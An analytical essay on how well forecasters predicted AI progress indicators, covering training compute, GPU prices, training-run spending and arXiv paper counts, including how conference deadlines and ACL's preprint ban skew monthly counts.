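The usefulness of compute as an indicator depends heavily on which estimate of efficiency growth is used. If compute grows 5-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, compute supplies 59% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. Its share falls to 47% if efficiency grows 6-fold a year, and to 28% if efficiency grows 60-fold, though the 60-fold rate is for followers and may not apply to leaders.

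*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) complicates this division by finding that some improvements only produce large gains at scale. It compares older language models, called LSTMs, with transformers, the design behind today's models. At 10¹⁵ operations a transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM, and at 3 × 10¹⁶ it was 26 times as efficient. If this trend is extended to the compute budgets of 2023, switching from LSTMs to transformers accounts for a 352-fold gain. Using more data with smaller models multiplies that gain by 3.7, and everything else the paper examined multiplies it by only another 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. If that is right, much of the measured progress in algorithms happened because developers scaled up a few old ideas, and compute accounts for a larger share of progress than in the usual split.

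However, the evidence is thin. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, so the figures for the largest models are extrapolated across four or five orders of magnitude. The experiments also did not cover improvements in training data, which may explain most of the gains, according to Epoch AI's review. That explanation fits the recent record better, since models improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute.

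### Compute that the usual figure misses

Post-training follows pre-training and teaches a model to follow instructions and, since late 2024, to reason at length before it answers. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), developers once used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, but the new reasoning methods let them cut pre-training about tenfold for the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training now needs $20 million of pre-training and the same amount of post-training, which reduces its training compute by almost 90%.

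Post-training compute then grew quickly, by one estimate tenfold every four months. At that rate, if it starts at 1% of pre-training compute, it matches pre-training after eight months, so the saving in compute can only happen once. Epoch AI therefore expected total training compute to start rising again.

Reasoning models also use more compute to answer each question. A model that writes fifty times as much before answering uses roughly fifty times as much compute per answer, none of which is counted in its training total. Two scores from the same model can differ simply because it used more compute per answer in one test than in the other.

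Figures for a final training run also leave out the experiments that made it possible, including failed attempts and small trials, and this omission is much larger. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, rather than to final training runs or serving users. OpenAI spent an estimated $5 billion on research and development compute that year, while GPT-4.5's final run probably cost a little under $500 million.

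Outsiders often cannot estimate the compute used in even the final run, because developers of the leading closed models of 2026 generally publish none of the quantities in either formula, including parameter count, amount of data and number of chips. It is also unclear which compute to count. If a large model writes the training data for a small one, part of the large model's compute arguably belongs in the small one's total.

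Secrecy probably changed the outcome of one question in the Metaculus tournament. Forecasters predicted the largest amount of compute that would be used to train a model by February 2023, in petaFLOP/s-days (one is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations). Their median was about 57,300, and the recorded result was about 31,700, at the 29th percentile of the forecast. But OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and kept it private until a month after the deadline. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, gives figures that imply about 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4, or 116,000 petaFLOP/s-days. That is almost exactly the forecast's upper quartile, so with GPT-4 included, the forecast would count as too low.

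### GPT-5

Each whole-numbered GPT model up to GPT-4 used about 100 times the training compute of its predecessor. GPT-5 would have needed around 10²⁷ operations to continue the pattern. But Epoch AI judges that GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released months earlier.

Judged by training compute alone, GPT-5 should have been slightly worse than GPT-4.5. On Ho and colleagues' scale it scored 2.65, the highest of any model at the time, against 2.09 for GPT-4.5. Closing that gap with compute alone would have taken about 28 times GPT-4.5's compute (e^(0.56/k), with k = 0.168). If k is instead taken from a single Llama family, the multiple could be anywhere from 16 to 106, which is a large error even at the low end.

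Epoch AI attributes the drop to a lack of time. Adding post-training was a cheaper way to improve a model, but OpenAI didn't have time to run the experiments and create the specialized data needed to do this on a model as large as GPT-4.5. It was under pressure from competitors, including Anthropic, whose models were better at coding, so it did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model.

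This doesn't mean that scaling had stopped working, because GPT-4.5 was about as good as expected from its pre-training. A cheaper way to improve was available. OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5, although the final training run took less.

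GPT-5 was not an isolated case. In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute. At fivefold growth a year, compute would have risen 56-fold over that period. These figures are compatible because the fivefold trend tracks the models trained with the most compute, which are often not the best ones. Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's training compute without clearly beating its rivals. Grok 4 cost about $500 million to train but scored 2.51 on the capability scale, below GPT-5.

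Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, but there is no published figure for its training compute, so outsiders can only guess whether the prediction was right.

### Graphics cards in a shortage

The tournament's two largest misses on compute were forecasts of how many points per dollar the best-value graphics cards would score on G3D Mark, a 3D graphics benchmark. For June 2021, the median forecast was 62.9 and the actual figure was 40.8. For January 2022, the median forecast was 68.8 and the actual figure was 23.2. Forecasters had given only about a 2% chance to anything below 40 for that date.

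Price data support Prieto's explanation that scarce supply and cryptocurrency miners, who ran graphics cards to earn coins, had pushed prices up. TechSpot's *GPU Pricing 2021 Update* (2021) found cards selling at 2.3 times their list price on average, down from 2.9 times a month earlier. It tracked card prices alongside the price of Ethereum, which people mined with these cards. The data can't separate the effect of mining from that of scarce supply, but the markup is more than enough to explain the June result. Prices about 54% above what forecasters expected would have been enough.

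PassMark's *Price Performance* divides each card's test score by its lowest current retail price, so a shortage that raises prices can look like technical decline. The next table applies this measure to two Nvidia cards, using May 2021 scores throughout and prices from PassMark's *High End Video Card Chart* (2020) and *Video Card (GPU) Benchmark Charts* (2021). The last row shows what the newer card's score per dollar would have been at Nvidia's list price.

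| Card | Price | Score | Points per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 2080 Ti, February 2020 | $1,060 | 21,689 | 20.5 |
| RTX 2080 Ti, May 2021 | $2,390 | 21,689 | 9.1 |
| RTX 3070, May 2021 | $800 | 21,781 | 27.2 |
| RTX 3070 at list price | $499 | 21,781 | 43.6 |

The 2080 Ti's performance per dollar fell by more than half because its price rose while its speed stayed the same. Meanwhile, Nvidia had become able to make an equally fast card to sell for less than half the 2080 Ti's 2020 price, but buyers got only part of that improvement.

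PassMark's GPU prices are rough. AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing* notes that PassMark doesn't make clear where they come from. In the May 2021 list, an RTX 3080 cost $900 and the slower Radeon RX 6800 XT cost $1,913, which suggests that some prices were out of date or were for cards nobody could buy.

The spike was temporary, as Prieto thought. Graphics card prices fell by an average of 15% in May 2022, according to Tom's Hardware's *Graphics Card Prices Dropped by 15% on Average in May*. TechRadar's *Majority of current-gen GPUs now selling at or below recommended price* reported that most of Nvidia's current cards were by then about 20% above list price and still getting cheaper. A later result in Metaculus' *What will be the average top price performance (in G3D Mark /$)* was 80.1 points per dollar, well above the median forecasts for the two dates the crowd got wrong.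 But forecasting for the June question stayed open until mid-February 2021, when cards were already expensive. The crowd seems to have expected prices to fall back within months, and that part of the error was avoidable.

AI companies mostly buy data-center chips, whose prices have followed a different trend. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* finds that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after adjusting for inflation, but it is roughly 200 times as powerful, so the price per unit of computing power has fallen.

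Even this measure jumps for reasons that have more to do with sales than with invention. It rose by 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over the market. It also includes profit margins. Google's TPU v6e appears to offer two and a half times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300, partly because Epoch AI prices Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners and Nvidia's at what customers pay. The rate of improvement also depends on the number format. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* cites an earlier estimate that the doubling time was 4.4 years for 32-bit arithmetic and 1.8 years for a fast form of 16-bit arithmetic.

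### Spending on the largest training run

Total training compute is the money spent on a run multiplied by the operations each dollar buys. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) estimates that the cost of final training runs grew about 3.2-fold a year from 2009 to 2022. Multiplied by the 1.49-fold yearly gain in chip performance per dollar, that gives 4.7-fold, close to the 5-fold growth in compute. This is only a rough check because the two periods don't overlap, but it suggests that spending has driven most of the growth. An accurate forecast of compute therefore requires an accurate forecast of spending, even when the forecast of chip prices is good.

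Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament badly mispredicted the cost of compute for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024. The median forecast was $35 million among superforecasters and $60 million among experts, according to a post Rose Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute. Forecasts for later years implied that this cost would grow 6% to 11% a year among superforecasters and 6% to 20% among experts, while Epoch AI's range for the same growth rate was 34% to 91%.

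Those who expected low spending wrote that training costs had stayed around $10 million for several years and that technology companies were cutting back. They expected cheaper chips and better algorithms to reduce costs, and a shortage of text to keep models small. One team thought GPT-4 would not be much larger than Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from earlier that year. The experts began with much higher forecasts but lowered them after discussion with the other participants.

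By September 2025, when Epoch AI wrote about GPT-5, Grok 4 had cost about $500 million to train and GPT-4.5 only slightly less. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, so whether it counts toward the 2024 question depends on how one dates the experiment. Either way, the forecasts were far too low. $35 million growing at 11% a year takes more than 25 years to reach $500 million, and $60 million growing at 20% a year takes about 12. Extending the 3.2-fold annual trend from $10 million in 2022 would have given $100 million for 2024 and about $320 million for 2025, much closer than either group's forecast.

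Superforecasters may have underestimated improvements in hardware, as they did spending. Their median forecasts implied that the price of computing would halve every 4.1 years between 2024 and 2050, but performance per dollar for AI chips has been doubling every 1.7 years. However, three years of data on AI chips aren't enough to settle whether a 26-year forecast about processors in general is wrong.

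The claim that forecasters overestimate compute therefore depends on which questions they answered. The Metaculus crowd overestimated government supercomputers and the value of gaming cards during a shortage. On the size of the largest training run, the quantity closest to AI progress, its one clear overestimate becomes an underestimate once GPT-4 is included. The 2022 participants were a different group, so their error doesn't cancel the Metaculus result, but it shows that forecasters can underestimate an input to AI by roughly a factor of ten, a larger miss than any the Metaculus crowd made on compute.

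## Counting research papers

Forecasters in the Metaculus tournament overestimated publication counts more consistently than any other kind of indicator. The publication questions were all about preprints on arXiv, the server where most AI researchers post their papers. Anyone can check these counts, but several reasonable ways of counting papers on the same subject give very different totals, and none of them measures how much the papers achieved.

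### How a count is made

Each author who posts a paper on arXiv chooses a primary category, such as computation and language or computer vision, and may cross-list the paper in others. Revised versions stay under the original entry, so they don't add to the count. Counting the papers in a category only requires deciding whether to include those cross-listed from elsewhere. But many subjects have no category of their own, including reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), few-shot learning (learning a task from a handful of examples) and AI safety. Counting papers on these subjects requires a keyword search, and the result depends on the keywords chosen.

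The table gives the number of papers that various title searches would find among the first fifty in arXiv's computation and language list for 2025, *Authors and titles for 2025* (2025). All fifty have computation and language as their primary category.

| Search | Papers found, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Whole category | 50 |
| "language model" or "LLM" | 23 |
| "large language model" or "LLM" | 19 |
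| "large language model" | 10 |
| "natural language processing" or "NLP" | 2 |

Adding a common abbreviation to the search almost doubles the count for large language models. The last row is the strangest because natural language processing is the usual name for the whole field, yet its researchers rarely put it in a title. Searching abstracts as well would find more papers, including some that mention the subject only in passing.

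About a dozen of the fifty also appear under machine learning, so adding the two categories' totals would count them twice. Two others are conference papers from 2019 and 2022 that their authors posted only in January 2025. A count by posting date therefore includes some old research.

Vocabulary also changes over the course of a long forecast. In 2020 "few-shot learning" was mostly the name of a research problem. Since then, putting a few worked examples in a language model's prompt has become routine, and papers on other subjects describe their prompts as "few-shot". A search for "few-shot" can therefore return more papers each year even if no more people study the original problem. A search for AI safety papers can instead undercount them, because a list of terms fixed in 2020 may miss papers on "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions.

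### The forecasts for 2021 to 2023

In the tournament's first round, Metaculus (2020) asked how many computation and language papers would appear between 14 December 2020 and 14 June 2021. The community's median forecast was 4,391, which was 12% higher than the actual count of 3,938. The next table gives this question and thirteen others, with a minus sign where the median was too low.

| Subject | Median forecast | Result | Median above result by |
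|---|---|---|---|
| **Six months from 14 December 2020** | | | |
| Computation and language | 4,391 | 3,938 | 12% |
| Computer vision | 9,045 | 8,210 | 10% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,748 | 1,590 | 10% |
| AI safety and interpretability | 287 | 260 | 10% |
| Few-shot learning | 749 | 744 | 1% |
| Multi-modal learning | 106 | 109 | −3% |
| **One year from 14 January 2021** | | | |
| Natural language processing | 9,585 | 8,070 | 19% |
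| Computer vision | 19,570 | 17,200 | 14% |
| Reinforcement learning | 4,031 | 3,375 | 19% |
| Few-shot learning | 1,787 | 1,671 | 7% |
| AI safety and interpretability | 583 | 560 | 4% |
| Multi-modal learning | 256 | 248 | 3% |
| **Two years from 14 February 2021** | | | |
| Few-shot learning | 4,410 | 4,090 | 8% |
| AI safety and interpretability | 1,464 | 1,211 | 21% |

Thirteen of the fourteen median forecasts were too high. The exception was the six-month question on multi-modal learning (combining text with images or sound), for which Metaculus (2020) recorded three or four more papers than the median. The periods overlap and one paper can count under several subjects, so this is weaker evidence of bias than it looks.

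Five results fell below the middle half of the forecast: both counts for computer vision, the one-year counts for natural language processing and reinforcement learning, and the six-month count for computation and language, which missed the lower quartile by only five papers. The natural language processing count was the clearest miss after reinforcement learning, falling more than 900 papers below the lower quartile of 8,998 (Metaculus, 2021). The crowd's forecasts for few-shot learning and AI safety were all too high, but the results stayed inside the middle half.

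The one-year misses look worse partly because the crowd was more confident. On the six-month reinforcement learning question, Metaculus shows quartiles about 15% either side of the median. For the full year, Metaculus (2021) shows them only about 6% either side, although forecasters had to look further ahead. Busy and quiet months average out more over a longer period, which is a reason for a narrower range, but this doesn't correct a wrong assumption about growth.

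The crowd seems to have assumed too much growth. Metaculus' *How many Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition e-prints will be published* (2020) has a median forecast of 9,045 papers for the first six months. Subtracting that from the one-year median of 19,570 in Metaculus' 2021 question of the same title leaves about 10,500 for the second half of the year, a rise of 16%. The same subtraction with the actual counts gives about 9,000, a rise of 9% or 10%. These figures are rough because the one-year period began a month after the six-month period.

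Forecasters could also have made better use of the count so far. The six-month questions stayed open until mid-February 2021, when a third of the period was over and anyone could look up how many papers had appeared. If papers had arrived evenly, about 1,300 of the 3,938 computation and language papers would already have been online. The median forecast would then have implied about 3,080 more, compared with the actual 2,625, an error of about 17% on the part still unknown. But papers don't arrive evenly, because of the conference cycles that Prieto worried about.

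### The forecasts to 2027 and beyond

On the long-range questions, by contrast, the crowd's final central estimates were at the top of the range on which people could forecast. Metaculus (2020) gives more than 50,000 reinforcement learning papers between December 2020 and the start of 2031. For few-shot learning, Metaculus (2020) gives more than 20,000 papers from 2020 through 2026. The question writers had evidently not expected estimates that high. Forecasting closed only in early 2025, so the final estimates could draw on four years of actual counts.

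However, the crowd only narrowly reached these limits. In late 2024, Metaculus listed the two estimates at 49,800 and 19,200. A later copy of the reinforcement learning question (Metaculus, 2020) shows 54.5% of the probability above 50,000 and a lower quartile of about 38,500.

That lower quartile is hard to defend. At 2021's pace of 3,375 papers a year, the ten-year total would be about 34,000. On a separate question, Metaculus (2021) estimates 35,600 papers from 2021 to the start of 2027, which requires growth of about 22% a year from the 2021 level, to about 9,000 papers in 2026. Four more years at 9,000 a year would bring the total to roughly 72,000. Forecasters who believed the 2027 estimate should have been much surer that the total would pass 50,000 by 2031. Some had probably entered their numbers years earlier and never updated them.

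For natural language processing, arXiv's own totals provide a partial check. Metaculus (2021) estimated 110,000 papers from January 2021 to January 2030, with an upper quartile of 147,000. arXiv lists 23,690 computation and language papers for 2025, 2.9 times the 8,070 that Metaculus counted for its one-year question. *Authors and titles for February 2025* (2025) lists 2,414 of these, 61% of what the field had posted in the tournament's first six-month period.

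Annual output rose from 8,070 papers to 23,690 in four years, or about 31% a year. If growth was steady, the field posted about 74,000 papers from 2021 through 2025. Four more years at the 2025 level would bring the total to about 169,000, well above the upper quartile. For the total to reach only 110,000, annual output would have to fall by more than 60% immediately and stay at that lower level.

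The calculation assumes that papers are counted the same way for the Metaculus question as in arXiv's list. If the list includes cross-listed papers that don't count for the question, the true growth is slower. But even if only 60% of the listed papers qualify, the total reaches about 111,000 with no growth after 2025. The long-run forecast therefore looks too low, probably by a wide margin.

No such check is available for the narrower subjects, but their forecasts also require fast growth. Metaculus' *How many e-prints on AI Safety, Interpretability or Explainability will be published* (2020) estimates 7,121 papers from 2021 through 2026. About 1,200 appeared in the two years to February 2023, so the rest of the period would need about 1,500 a year, two and a half times the earlier pace. For multi-modal learning, Metaculus (2021) has a median forecast of 8,412 papers over the ten years to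 February 2031, with quartiles of about 5,000 and 15,270. The upper quartile is three times the lower. This range is far wider than on any of the short-term questions, which is sensible for a subject that had about 250 papers in 2021.

The finding that forecasters overestimate publication counts is about 2021 and 2022. The last resolved questions ended in February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT came out. By 2025 the yearly count of language research papers was nearly three times its 2021 level. For language research, the only subject with a usable current total, the crowd's long-run forecast seems to have been too low, even though much of that growth was already visible.

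### Effort, attention and results

More papers usually mean that more people are working on a subject, or that they are splitting their work into smaller pieces. Neither guarantees faster progress. The economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, write the relation as

growth = research productivity × number of researchers.

Their best-known example is the computer chip. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, a steady growth rate of 35% a year. Maintaining that rate took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s, so each researcher contributed less than an eighteenth as much to it. Anyone measuring progress by counting chip researchers or their papers would have wrongly concluded that it had sped up greatly.

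For language research, the formula allows a range of possibilities, and the paper count alone cannot show which is correct. The field produced 2.9 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2021. If it advanced at the same rate in both years, the average paper contributed about a third as much in 2025. If the average contribution held steady, progress was 2.9 times as fast.

One objection to Bloom and his co-authors is that their result depends on measuring progress in percentages. A doubling in 2010 added far more transistors than a doubling in 1971, so each researcher's output rose if it is measured by the number of transistors added. Which unit is right depends on what the progress is for. The objection is fair, but it doesn't make the paper count a better measure, because the count doesn't track progress in either unit.

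Results are also spread very unevenly across papers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, discussed above, estimates that the switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for about 72% of the total efficiency gain on a logarithmic scale. Researchers at Google introduced the transformer in a single 2017 paper, which added one to that year's count for computation and language. Crediting the paper with that whole gain would be too generous, because it built on earlier work and others later refined the design. Still, a perfect forecast of the number of language papers in 2017 would have given no information about the most important one.

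New ideas may be harder to notice in a larger field. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published 100,000. Chu and Evans argue that readers who can't keep up with new papers turn to those that are already well known. However, citations measure attention more than merit, and a field could also concentrate on a few papers because they were the best.

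The best argument for counting papers is that nobody knows beforehand which one will matter. If every paper had one chance in 10,000 of being a breakthrough, the 2021 total for language research would yield 0.8 breakthroughs on average and the 2025 total 2.4. More papers would then mean faster progress, even though almost none of them would be breakthroughs. This argument holds only if the extra papers are about as good as the earlier ones. When a subject becomes fashionable, many of the new papers are likely to be small variations on a recent, well-known result, and in that case the count rises because of progress that has already happened.

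### Unpublished work, AI-written text and new rules

Three changes since the tournament have altered what the count includes.

Leading laboratories now publish less of their most valuable research. In the GPT-4 report it posted on arXiv in March 2023, OpenAI withheld the model's size, its training compute and how it built the dataset. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind, previously one of the most open laboratories, had introduced a six-month embargo on strategic papers about generative AI and made it harder to get papers approved.

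When companies withhold or delay papers, the count falls or lags, but only slightly. If the leading companies together held back 500 language papers a year, that would reduce the 2025 total by about 2%. The greater harm is to the count's value as a measure of progress, because the missing papers are the ones closest to the best models. Secrecy also doesn't always reduce the count. The GPT-4 report leaves out details, but it is still one entry on arXiv, as it would have been with every detail included.

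AI help with writing increases the number of papers. *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that researchers on arXiv whose abstracts showed signs of such help went on to post about a third more papers than comparable researchers. On two servers for biology and the social sciences, the difference was over 50%. *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that language models had modified up to 22% of the text in computer-science abstracts by September 2024, though much of this may be polishing that doesn't affect the number of papers.

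These figures may overstate the effect, since people who take up a new writing tool may be entering a productive period anyway, and the method misses light or well-disguised use. If the figures are accurate, the tools account for a modest part of the growth. If half of all language researchers had used the tools in 2025 and written a third more papers as a result, the total would have been about 17% higher than without them. Without that increase, there would have been about 20,300 papers, still two and a half times the 2021 figure.

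Kusumegi and colleagues also found that more complex writing went with a better chance of publication in a journal or at a conference among papers without signs of AI help, but with a worse chance among papers that had them. When fluent prose took effort, it was some evidence that the authors had put effort into the research too. AI help weakens this clue to quality, so a rising paper count now comes with less evidence of that effort.

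Software can also produce the whole paper. *The AI Scientist* (Lu et al., 2024) described a system that proposed ideas, ran small machine-learning experiments and wrote up the results for less than $15 a paper. The early papers were weak, but at that price the number of papers no longer has to depend on the number of researchers, and the main limit becomes what arXiv's moderators accept.

arXiv has begun to tighten that limit. On 31 October 2025 it announced that its computer-science section would take review articles and position papers (papers that argue for an opinion) only after a journal or conference had accepted them through peer review. It explained that language models had made such papers quick to write, that it was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, and that most were little more than annotated lists of references. Formally these papers had always been at the moderators'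 discretion, so arXiv called the change one of practice and not of policy.

In January 2026 arXiv also made it harder for newcomers to post. Before then, an email address at a university or research institute was enough to qualify many first-time authors. They now also need an earlier arXiv paper in a related field, or else a personal endorsement from an established author.

Both rules lower the count. The rule on reviews also delays some papers, because a survey that takes eight months to pass peer review now enters the count eight months later, and one that no journal or conference accepts never enters it. Moderation alone could therefore explain a slower rise in computer-science preprints after October 2025. The newcomer rule probably has a smaller effect, since most people can find a co-author or colleague to endorse them, but it most affects researchers outside established groups.

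Several long-range Metaculus questions, including those on few-shot learning and AI safety, run to the end of 2026. The stricter practice on reviews applies to their final fourteen months, and forecasters could not have known about it when the questions closed in early 2025. This change may explain the results if they come in slightly low. AI-assisted writing will have contributed to any high results, but the totals alone won't show by how much.

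## How conference deadlines distort preprint counts

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, which have fixed deadlines, rather than in journals, which take papers all year. Their preprints therefore reach arXiv in bursts. Prieto suspected that a count over about six months might depend more on these deadlines than on the growth of the field. If he was right, the crowd may have misjudged the timing of submissions rather than the pace of research.

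### The conference year

The table shows the timetable for some of the main conferences of 2021.

| Conference | Field | Papers due | Decisions | Meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI | AI in general | September 2020 | December 2020 | February |
| ICLR | Machine learning | October 2020 | January | May |
| NAACL | Language | November 2020 | March | June |
| CVPR | Computer vision | November 2020 | around 1 March | June |
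| ICML | Machine learning | February | May | July |
| ACL | Language | February | May | August |
| EMNLP | Language | May | August | November |
| NeurIPS | Machine learning | May | September | December |

Authors tend to post a paper around the time they submit it, after it is accepted, or when the conference meets. Posting around submission establishes that they had the idea first and gives them readers months before the decision. Posting after acceptance lets them share a corrected version that carries the conference's name. Authors' comments on arXiv often show which time they chose. In the January 2021 list for *Computation and Language*, many papers are marked as accepted at AAAI or at EACL, a European language conference, both of which had recently announced their decisions. A paper on filling gaps in ancient Akkadian texts, listed in *Authors and titles for September 2021* (2021),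 is marked as accepted at EMNLP.

The table below gives monthly totals, including papers cross-listed from other categories. The language figures come from arXiv's monthly lists, such as *Authors and titles for July 2021* (2021). The other figures come from *Article statistics for 2020* (2020) and *Article statistics for 2025* (2025).

| Month | Language, 2021 | All computer science, 2020 | All computer science, 2025 |
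|---|---|---|---|
| January | 469 | 4,271 | 9,602 |
| February | about 515 | 5,273 | 11,899 |
| March | 544 | 5,572 | 13,100 |
| April | 929 | 6,007 | 11,359 |
| May | 693 | 5,731 | 14,493 |
| June | 910 | 7,057 | 13,544 |
| July | 454 | 6,515 | 12,267 |
| August | about 415 | 5,444 | 11,928 |
| September | 1,111 | 5,601 | 14,261 |
| October | 880 | 7,401 | 15,239 |
| November | 488 | 6,302 | 12,487 |
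| December | 655 | 6,268 | 12,039 |

The two approximate figures come from subtracting known monthly counts from the results of two tournament questions. Metaculus (2020) recorded 3,938 language papers from mid-December 2020 to mid-June 2021, which leaves about 515 for February. The one-year total was 8,070, which leaves about 415 for August. Both estimates assume that papers arrived evenly within any month that a question's period only partly covered. The fact that the remainders are plausible also suggests that Metaculus counted cross-listed papers, as arXiv's lists do.

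Monthly counts of language papers spike much more sharply than those for computer science as a whole, where the peaks and troughs of fields with different timetables partly cancel out. September 2021 had more than two and a half times as many language papers as August. Machine-learning papers spike in February, when ICML's deadline falls. The field's main category had 1,597 papers in January 2021 and 2,264 in February, according to *Authors and titles for cs.LG in Feb 2021* (2021) and the list for the month before. The statistics category for machine learning, which shares many of the same papers, went from 318 to 597.

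In computer science as a whole, the first peak of 2020 came in June because NeurIPS and EMNLP had postponed their May deadlines during the pandemic. By 2025 the peak was back in May. R-bloggers' *Should you Submit Papers before Christmas?* found that May's share of all arXiv papers had risen in later years, and attributed the rise to machine-learning deadlines such as NeurIPS's. Its author had no good explanation for the high submission numbers in October and November. In machine learning, ICLR's deadline and the NeurIPS decisions probably contribute, but they can't explain an autumn peak in physics.

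### The ban on posting during review

Rules about preprints can shift a burst of preprints by months. The clearest case is a ban introduced in 2018 by the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the ACL conference and several related ones. Reviewers at these conferences aren't supposed to know who wrote a paper, and a preprint with the authors' names on it reveals it.

Under the old guidelines of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), an anonymity period ran from one month before the submission deadline until the paper was accepted, rejected or withdrawn. During that time, authors could not post a version with their names on it. They could keep an earlier preprint online, but had to declare it and could not publicise or update it. ACL's *Submission, Review and Citation Policy* explains that the ban on updates was meant to prevent "flag planting", in which authors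 post a placeholder early and fill in the real paper later.

For EMNLP 2021, which had a deadline in May and decisions in late August, the ban on posting preprints lasted more than four months. Authors had to post by about mid-April or wait until the decision. April and September were the two busiest months for language papers that year, and July and August were the two quietest. ACL's ban ran from early January to early May, which fits the quiet first quarter and the busy June. The April peak probably also includes papers accepted at NAACL in March, whose authors were finishing their final versions, so the monthly pattern is consistent with an effect of the ban but doesn't prove one.

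*The Double Bind* (Pranav, Storks and Lauscher, 2026) reports that the ban was criticized mainly for hurting early-career researchers, who could not promote their work and might see someone else publish something similar first. A graduate student interviewed for the paper said that people at better-resourced institutions had a better chance of finishing a paper a month early and posting it before the ban began.

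On 12 January 2024, ACL adopted a working group's recommendation to end the anonymity period, starting with the 15 February deadline. Submissions must still be anonymous, but authors may post and discuss their work under their own names at any time. According to NAACL's *Anonymity policy changes*, papers from the previous review round, in December 2023, stayed under the old rule until 15 February and could then go online. The end of the ban therefore also released a backlog of papers.

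Pranav and colleagues searched arXiv for 46,923 papers published at the association's conferences and journals. The share already online before the submission deadline rose from 19.9% in 2023 to 39.3% in 2024 and 47.8% in 2025. The end of the ban can't explain all of this rise, since early posting was already becoming more common while the ban was in force. In 2019 the share was about 8% at both the most and the least prolific institutions. But the measure leaves out papers posted in the weeks just after a deadline, when the ban also applied, so the full change in posting dates may be larger.

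The monthly counts also seem to show a shift. About 6% of 2021's language papers appeared in February, when submissions to the ACL conference were under the ban. In 2025, 10% did, or 2,414 of 23,690. February's share of all computer science papers hardly changed, from 7.4% in 2020 to 7.8% in 2025. This is weak evidence, since it compares one month in two years and other conferences also changed their dates, but the shift is in the expected direction.

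### An invented example

Suppose a hypothetical field publishes 4,500 papers in the first half of a year and 5,500 in the second, and each half's count is 25% higher than in the same half of the previous year. Annual growth of 25% is equivalent to about 11.8% per half-year, since √1.25 ≈ 1.118. A forecaster who knows the growth rate but ignores the seasons therefore multiplies the latest count by 1.118 to predict the next one.

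| Half-year | Papers | Forecast from the half before | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, first half | 4,500 | | |
| Year 1, second half | 5,500 | 5,031 | −9% |
| Year 2, first half | 5,625 | 6,149 | +9% |
| Year 2, second half | 6,875 | 6,289 | −9% |

The forecast for the first half of year 2 is about 9% too high, although growth never changed. Someone who also estimated growth by comparing the two halves of year 1 would find a 22% rise, from 4,500 to 5,500. Another 22% rise would give a forecast of about 6,720, which is almost 20% too high.

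Over a long series, the errors alternate between too high and too low and roughly cancel. But the tournament's six-month questions nearly all covered winter and spring. If fewer preprints were posted in that half of the year, the same mistake would have made those forecasts consistently too high, which would have looked like a bias.

The simplest fix is to forecast from the same months a year earlier. Adding 25% to 4,500 papers gives 5,625, which matches the actual count. Another is to forecast whole years, since any twelve consecutive months include each season once. The total rises from 10,000 papers in year 1 to 12,500 in year 2, an increase of 25%.

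The third repair, seasonal adjustment, lets a forecaster use the most recent count. Each half gets a factor for how heavy it is once growth has been removed. Without growth, the second half of year 1 would have had 5,500/1.118, or 4,919 papers. The geometric mean of 4,500 and 4,919 is 4,705, so the factors are 4,500/4,705 = 0.956 and 4,919/4,705 = 1.046. Then

forecast = (latest count / its factor) × growth × (factor of the coming half)

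= (5,500 / 1.046) × 1.118 × 0.956,

which again gives about 5,625. Removing growth first is essential. A forecaster who simply divided each half by the average of 5,000 would get factors of 0.9 and 1.1 and a forecast of about 5,030, which is 11% too low, because part of the growth has been mistaken for a season. Statisticians estimate the factors from several years of data, so that one odd year doesn't distort them.

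### When a deadline moves

All three repairs depend on conference dates staying the same from year to year. In the invented field, suppose 500 authors post their papers when a conference announces its decisions. If the announcement moves from 20 June to 10 June, a half-year that ends on 14 June gains 500 papers, or 9%. Even a full year that ends on 14 June gains 4% or 5%, because it includes both last year's announcement on 20 June and this year's on 10 June.

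This happened in language research in the tournament's first year. EMNLP met in November in both 2020 and 2021, but announced its decisions in mid-September in 2020 and in late August in 2021. The next table compares the same months in the two years.

| Month | 2020 | 2021 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 287 | 469 | +63% |
| June | 521 | 910 | +75% |
| September | 577 | 1,111 | +93% |
| October | 1,278 | 880 | −31% |
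| November | 603 | 488 | −19% |
| December | 625 | 655 | +5% |

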